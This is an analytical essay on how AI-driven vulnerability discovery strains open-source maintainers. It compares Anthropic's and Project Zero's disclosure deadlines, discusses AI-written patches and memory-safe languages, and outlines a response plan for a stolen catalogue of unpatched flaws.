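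The risk from attackers is a much stronger reason to find flaws that will be fixed than flaws that will only be stored, so it would make sense to search most intensively where somebody is ready to fix the flaws. Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects partly works this way. Maintainers have to sign up, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws. Infobae reports that maintainers had submitted 116 applications by the October announcement.

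This leaves out the projects with the least capacity, which attackers can also search. For an overworked project used by millions of people, the developer should still look for the most severe flaws, but send a few finished repairs instead of a long list of problems.

### Patches written by AI

Fixing a flaw usually involves triage, then writing, testing and installing a patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, adds two stages. Some updates need approval from a partner, such as a mobile network, and some take effect only after a further step, such as a restart.

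AI speeds up some of these stages much more than others. In May, Anthropic gave an average of two weeks for writing a patch. If the whole repair takes 60 days from report to protection, a model that wrote the patch instantly would cut that to 46 days. To shorten it much further, defenders also have to speed up checking, testing and installation.

AI systems could repair some flaws by themselves two years before Project Glasswing. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2024, a system in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found and patched a flaw in the widely used database SQLite3 without human help.

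*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked on a larger scale. In two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic sent Mozilla a total of 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the issues in the next version of the browser. At first, Anthropic's researchers checked every finding themselves. While they were checking and submitting the first one, Claude found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla asked them to send everything in bulk.

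Mozilla said it trusted the reports because each included a minimal test case, a detailed demonstration of the flaw, and a proposed patch. The same details that help developers repair a flaw would also be very useful to a thief who wanted to exploit it.

A model writes better patches if it can test its own work. Ben Asher and colleagues recommend at least two automatic checks:

1. Run the input that triggered the flaw on the patched program, to see whether the flaw is gone.
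2. Run the program's existing tests, to see whether the patch has broken anything else.

A patch can pass both checks and still leave another way to trigger the flaw, or break something the tests don't cover. Ben Asher and colleagues tell maintainers to review AI-written patches as carefully as any other outsider's, and the backwards fix that curl received in November shows why.

Companies now sell AI tools that find and patch flaws. Anthropic says its scanning tool, Claude Security, checks each finding a second time, writes a patch and puts it on a separate branch of the customer's code, where a person must approve it. Google and OpenAI also use AI to produce or check fixes.

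None of the three companies' descriptions gives the share of AI-written patches that programmers accept. Without that number, it's hard to tell how much time the patches save, because maintainers lose time studying and rejecting bad ones. Still, Jeremy Stanley wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* in April that maintainers on Stanley's projects were relying on AI tools to develop fixes, while facing "a seemingly unending deluge" of AI-assisted reports. A maintainer who pastes a secret report into an online AI tool may also leave a copy on the provider's servers.

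### Help for maintainers

Anthropic offers eligible maintainers six months of its Claude Ultra subscription for free, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). An internal fund pays for free scans. This support gives maintainers more computing power, but many mainly lack the time to check reports, review patches and prepare releases.

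Paying people to find flaws can worsen the shortage of engineers' time to fix them. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting most reports under its reward programme for flaws in its own open-source projects, including Android and Kubernetes. Google said the vast majority of the automated reports were invalid, according to Root.cz's *Google zastavil program odměn za nalezení chyb v open-source projektech*. Writing a convincing report takes almost no effort, but an engineer has to investigate each one. Paying maintainers for their hours or rewarding finished, tested repairs would do more to reduce the backlog.

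### Disclosure deadlines

Anthropic and Project Zero are both shortening the time before they publish a flaw, but their rules differ in several ways.

| Situation | Anthropic, reports sent in 2026 | Anthropic, reports sent from 1 January 2027 | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days | 90 days, then 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Lower severity | 90 days | 45 days | the same as for severe flaws |
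| Wait between the patch and full details | 45 days | 30 days | none |
| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Maintainer doesn't reply | outside coordinator after 30 days | outside coordinator after 15 days | publication at the deadline |
| Extension for a maintainer close to a fix | 14 days | 14 days | none |

If a maintainer releases a patch for a severe flaw on day 20, Anthropic will normally publish the full details on day 50 under its new rules. Project Zero will publish them on day 30 under its rules for 2028. If there is no patch, both will publish on day 30. Anthropic's extra wait helps users only against attackers who can't work out the flaw from the patch, and strong models are making that group smaller.

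Anthropic's wording is also confusing. VulnCheck pointed out that the earlier policy promised to share details after 90 days or once a patch came out, whichever was sooner, but elsewhere promised to wait 45 days after the patch. Anthropic has kept both statements with shorter periods. Anthropic may mean that a brief notice comes first and the full technical explanation later, but it should make this clear so that maintainers can plan their releases.

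OpenAI's policy is much more lenient towards software makers, because OpenAI usually publishes flaws only with the maker's consent. This avoids exposing users to an unpatched flaw, but it gives slow makers less reason to hurry.

Anthropic and Project Zero also disagree about severity. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects the harm it can do but not how likely attackers are to find it, so Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline. Anthropic gives minor flaws more time, which lets maintainers fix dangerous ones first. This suits overworked maintainers better, but it depends on accurate ratings. A rating can be very wrong, as F5 found when CVE-2025-53521 turned out to be critical months after it was patched. Anthropic also generally accepts the maintainer's rating in a dispute, so a maintainer could gain 15 days by calling a high-severity flaw medium.

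The new deadlines may apply to fewer reports than they seem to. Infobae reported in October that a finding no person has reviewed gets a deadline only if someone later confirms it, and 63% of the reports Anthropic had sent by November went out without an outside check. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic will also agree on separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard.

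### Are 30 days enough?

Project Zero consulted the companies that receive most of its reports before it changed its policy. They feared that an immediate cut to the disclosure deadline would give attackers details of unfixed flaws. They also expected to fix Project Zero's findings ahead of more dangerous ones from other people, or to give up on the deadline if they couldn't meet it. Project Zero responded by phasing in the cut over more than a year.

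The security researcher Marcus Hutchins thinks the change will drive maintainers to "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix every flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31.

That is encouraging, but Project Zero reports only serious flaws with a demonstrated effect, and its policy assumes high-quality reports. A volunteer who can fix one well-documented flaw in three weeks may not be able to fix 40 in the same time. Only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported had been patched by early November, a much worse record.

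A shorter deadline helps if it gets patches released sooner, because other people then have less time to find the same flaws. As a rough example, suppose a developer reports 100 flaws, and other people rediscover each at an illustrative rate of 1.4 times a year. Somebody else will have found about 29 of the flaws before they are patched if maintainers release every patch on day 90, compared with about 11 if they release every patch on day 30.

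But any flaw still unpatched on day 30 becomes public. If maintainers miss the 30-day deadline for more than about 20 of the 100 flaws, more flaws are exposed than with a 90-day deadline that everyone meets. At the older rediscovery rate of 0.06 a year, this happens if they miss it for more than about one flaw.

The comparison makes the longer deadline look better than it is, because maintainers miss that one too. But it also treats publication as no worse than rediscovery, although a published flaw is available to every attacker. Even with that added risk, Project Zero's 2026 record is good enough to justify a 30-day deadline. Anthropic's record doesn't justify one unless the company sends fewer reports at a time or sends patches that maintainers can use with little extra work.

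Someone who finds a flaw can also publish part of the information early. Since July 2025, Project Zero has published the software maker's name, the affected product and the deadline about a week after each report, without describing the flaw, according to Willis (2025). The trial was meant to shorten the delay before users get a fix. Early notice gives companies that depend on the product time to prepare for an update, but it also gives attackers with strong models a hint about where to search.

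### Protecting users before a patch is ready

Some large software makers have emergency systems that can fix a few urgent flaws much faster than their normal updates, but these systems can't handle thousands of flaws. Silvanovich urges other makers to plan for emergency fixes before they need them. Makers can sometimes protect users before a fix is ready by temporarily turning off the affected part of a program, though users lose that feature in the meantime.

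Automatic updates shorten the delay once a patch exists, but they spread a faulty patch just as quickly. ITPro reports that Microsoft paused its monthly updates for some Dell devices because of poor performance. A gradual release limits the damage but leaves many users exposed for longer.

An organisation can also block attacks before they reach the flawed program. If an overlong username triggers a flaw in a web server, for example, a filter in front of the server can reject such usernames. According to Meserole, AI can quickly write rules for detecting newly discovered attacks. But an attacker may find another way to trigger the flaw, and a rule that is too broad will block real customers. A published rule can also reveal the flaw.

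*Anthropic's Mythos is Here* (Mogull, 2026) recommends that organisations first find out what software they run, then install patches faster, then divide their networks so an intruder can't easily move between systems. Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, also suggests using firewalls from more than one company at critical points, so a single flaw doesn't open the whole network. This costs more and gives the organisation more products to patch.

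Protections inside software can help too. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. Mogull attributes this to the kernel's layers of protection. That result is from April, and newer models are much better at writing exploits. Mythos Preview's remote exploit for FreeBSD also shows that protection varies between systems.

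### Current advice from Britain and the United States

Britain's NCSC has told businesses to plan for a surge in security updates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Fronter AI Models Like Mythos and GPT-Cyber Mean for Modern Cybersecurity*. In the same article, Katie Moussouris advises reducing the number of systems and services that attackers can reach, because most organisations can't solve the problem by patching faster. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security workers, expects updates to arrive continually instead of every month or quarter.

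The US agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and it used to give federal agencies fixed deadlines to repair them. Its directive BOD 26-04 replaced those deadlines with a risk score, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The most urgent cases can still have very short deadlines. Agencies had three days to deal with a severe flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server, according to a July issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026).

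Risk scores help defenders spend limited time on the flaws that attackers are most likely to use, but they work best for flaws that are already public. An agency can't score a flaw listed in a stolen catalogue until someone tells it the flaw exists. Before then, dividing the network and removing unnecessary services are more useful because they don't require knowing where the flaw is.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

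Many severe flaws are memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for some data or using memory after releasing it. The older languages C and C++ rely on the programmer to avoid these errors. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, check for most of them automatically.

Anthropic's dashboard gives an idea of how many flaws this could prevent. Of the 95 CVE records it listed on 2 November, 65 (68%) describe reading or writing outside the reserved memory, or using memory after releasing it. The share might be lower across all software, because searching for crashes finds memory errors especially well.

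Memory-safe languages such as Rust wouldn't have prevented the wolfSSL flaw that let attackers forge certificates, because the cause was a missing or faulty check, not misused memory. These languages also let programmers turn off some protections. One of the 65 memory errors is in a Rust file in Suricata, a program that monitors networks for attacks.

The main obstacle is the huge amount of existing C and C++ code. Meserole points out that AI agents can translate old software into safer languages, which might make the switch affordable. But a translation can introduce new mistakes, and users would need to test and install what is in effect a new program. Maintainers could start with the parts that handle files or messages from strangers, since an attacker can reach those most easily.

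### What to do after a theft

Anthropic's disclosure policy has no procedure for a stolen catalogue of unpatched flaws, but two of its provisions would help. It lets the company change deadlines after "events beyond our reasonable control", and it sets a seven-day target for flaws that attackers are already using. OpenAI's policy lets the company share information with suitable third parties without the software maker's consent, so it could warn governments or the public if a maker didn't respond. It isn't clear whether any developer has published a full plan. Such a plan could include the steps below.

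In the first 24 hours, the developer would close the thief's access and preserve its logs. If the logs show which entries the thief opened, as Mozilla's did, the developer can begin with those. Otherwise it has to assume the thief has all of them.

The developer would then warn the people who can protect the most users, such as the makers of operating systems, browsers and server software, and the teams that prepare Linux updates. CISA, the NCSC and similar agencies could alert hospitals and power companies. The developer should use phone numbers or other contacts it verified before the theft, because the thief may be reading its email.

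Other AI companies should hear early too, since they may hold findings or patches for the same software. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have already agreed to share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Meserole runs.

Maintainers of the other affected projects should at least learn on the first day that the thief has details of their flaws. Sending hundreds of projects a long report at once would be chaotic, so the developer could first send a short message listing the worst flaws, with any patches it has and a date for the rest.

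The developer would also have to decide whether to warn Chinese manufacturers, which must report flaws to their government. If it didn't warn them, their customers would remain exposed to the thief.

During the first week, the developer should pay for extra programmers and reviewers, because maintainers couldn't fix everything alone. At their pace between May and November, they would patch about 23 of Anthropic's flaws in a week, so the developer would have to choose which of the remaining flaws to reveal without a patch.

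The choice depends on how many users could act on a warning and how many new attackers it would attract. Let a be the rate of attacks by people who already have the stolen entry, and b the extra rate if everyone learns of the flaw. Let s be the share of users who could protect themselves after a warning, for example by turning off a feature. Without a warning, the harm is proportional to a. With one, it is proportional to (1 − s)(a + b). Publication reduces the harm if

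**s > b / (a + b)**

If publication would add nine times as many attacks as the thief carries out alone, more than 90% of users would have to protect themselves for it to help. If the thief has already sold the catalogue widely and publication would increase attacks by only a quarter, just over 20% would be enough. Nobody could measure these rates accurately during an emergency, but to estimate them the developer would at least have to compare the risks of publishing and withholding the catalogue.

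A flaw in an optional part of a web server is a good candidate for early publication because the server's owners can turn that part off, but a flaw in the code that displays pictures on every phone is a poor one because users can't do much until a patch arrives.

The developer can often warn users without describing the flaw. Cisco did something similar after the Vault 7 leak by telling customers to turn off a feature before it had a patch. The warning should name the product and the setting to change, but not the file that contains the flaw, because the HoF-Bench experiment showed that even cheap models can find many flaws once they have the right files. Naming the product will still lead some attackers to search it.

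In the first month, maintainers should release related patches together where they can, because each patch may help attackers find similar flaws in the same software. The developer should also recheck entries it rated as minor, in case some are more serious. Companies that use the affected software need to check for intrusions since the earliest date the thief could have had access, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

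To make that check possible, the developer has to announce when the theft began. It should also publish the full details of each flaw once most users are protected. It should repeat the calculation for flaws that are still unpatched after a month. If copies of the catalogue have spread by then, *a* is larger and *b* is smaller, so a public warning makes sense even if fewer users can act on it.
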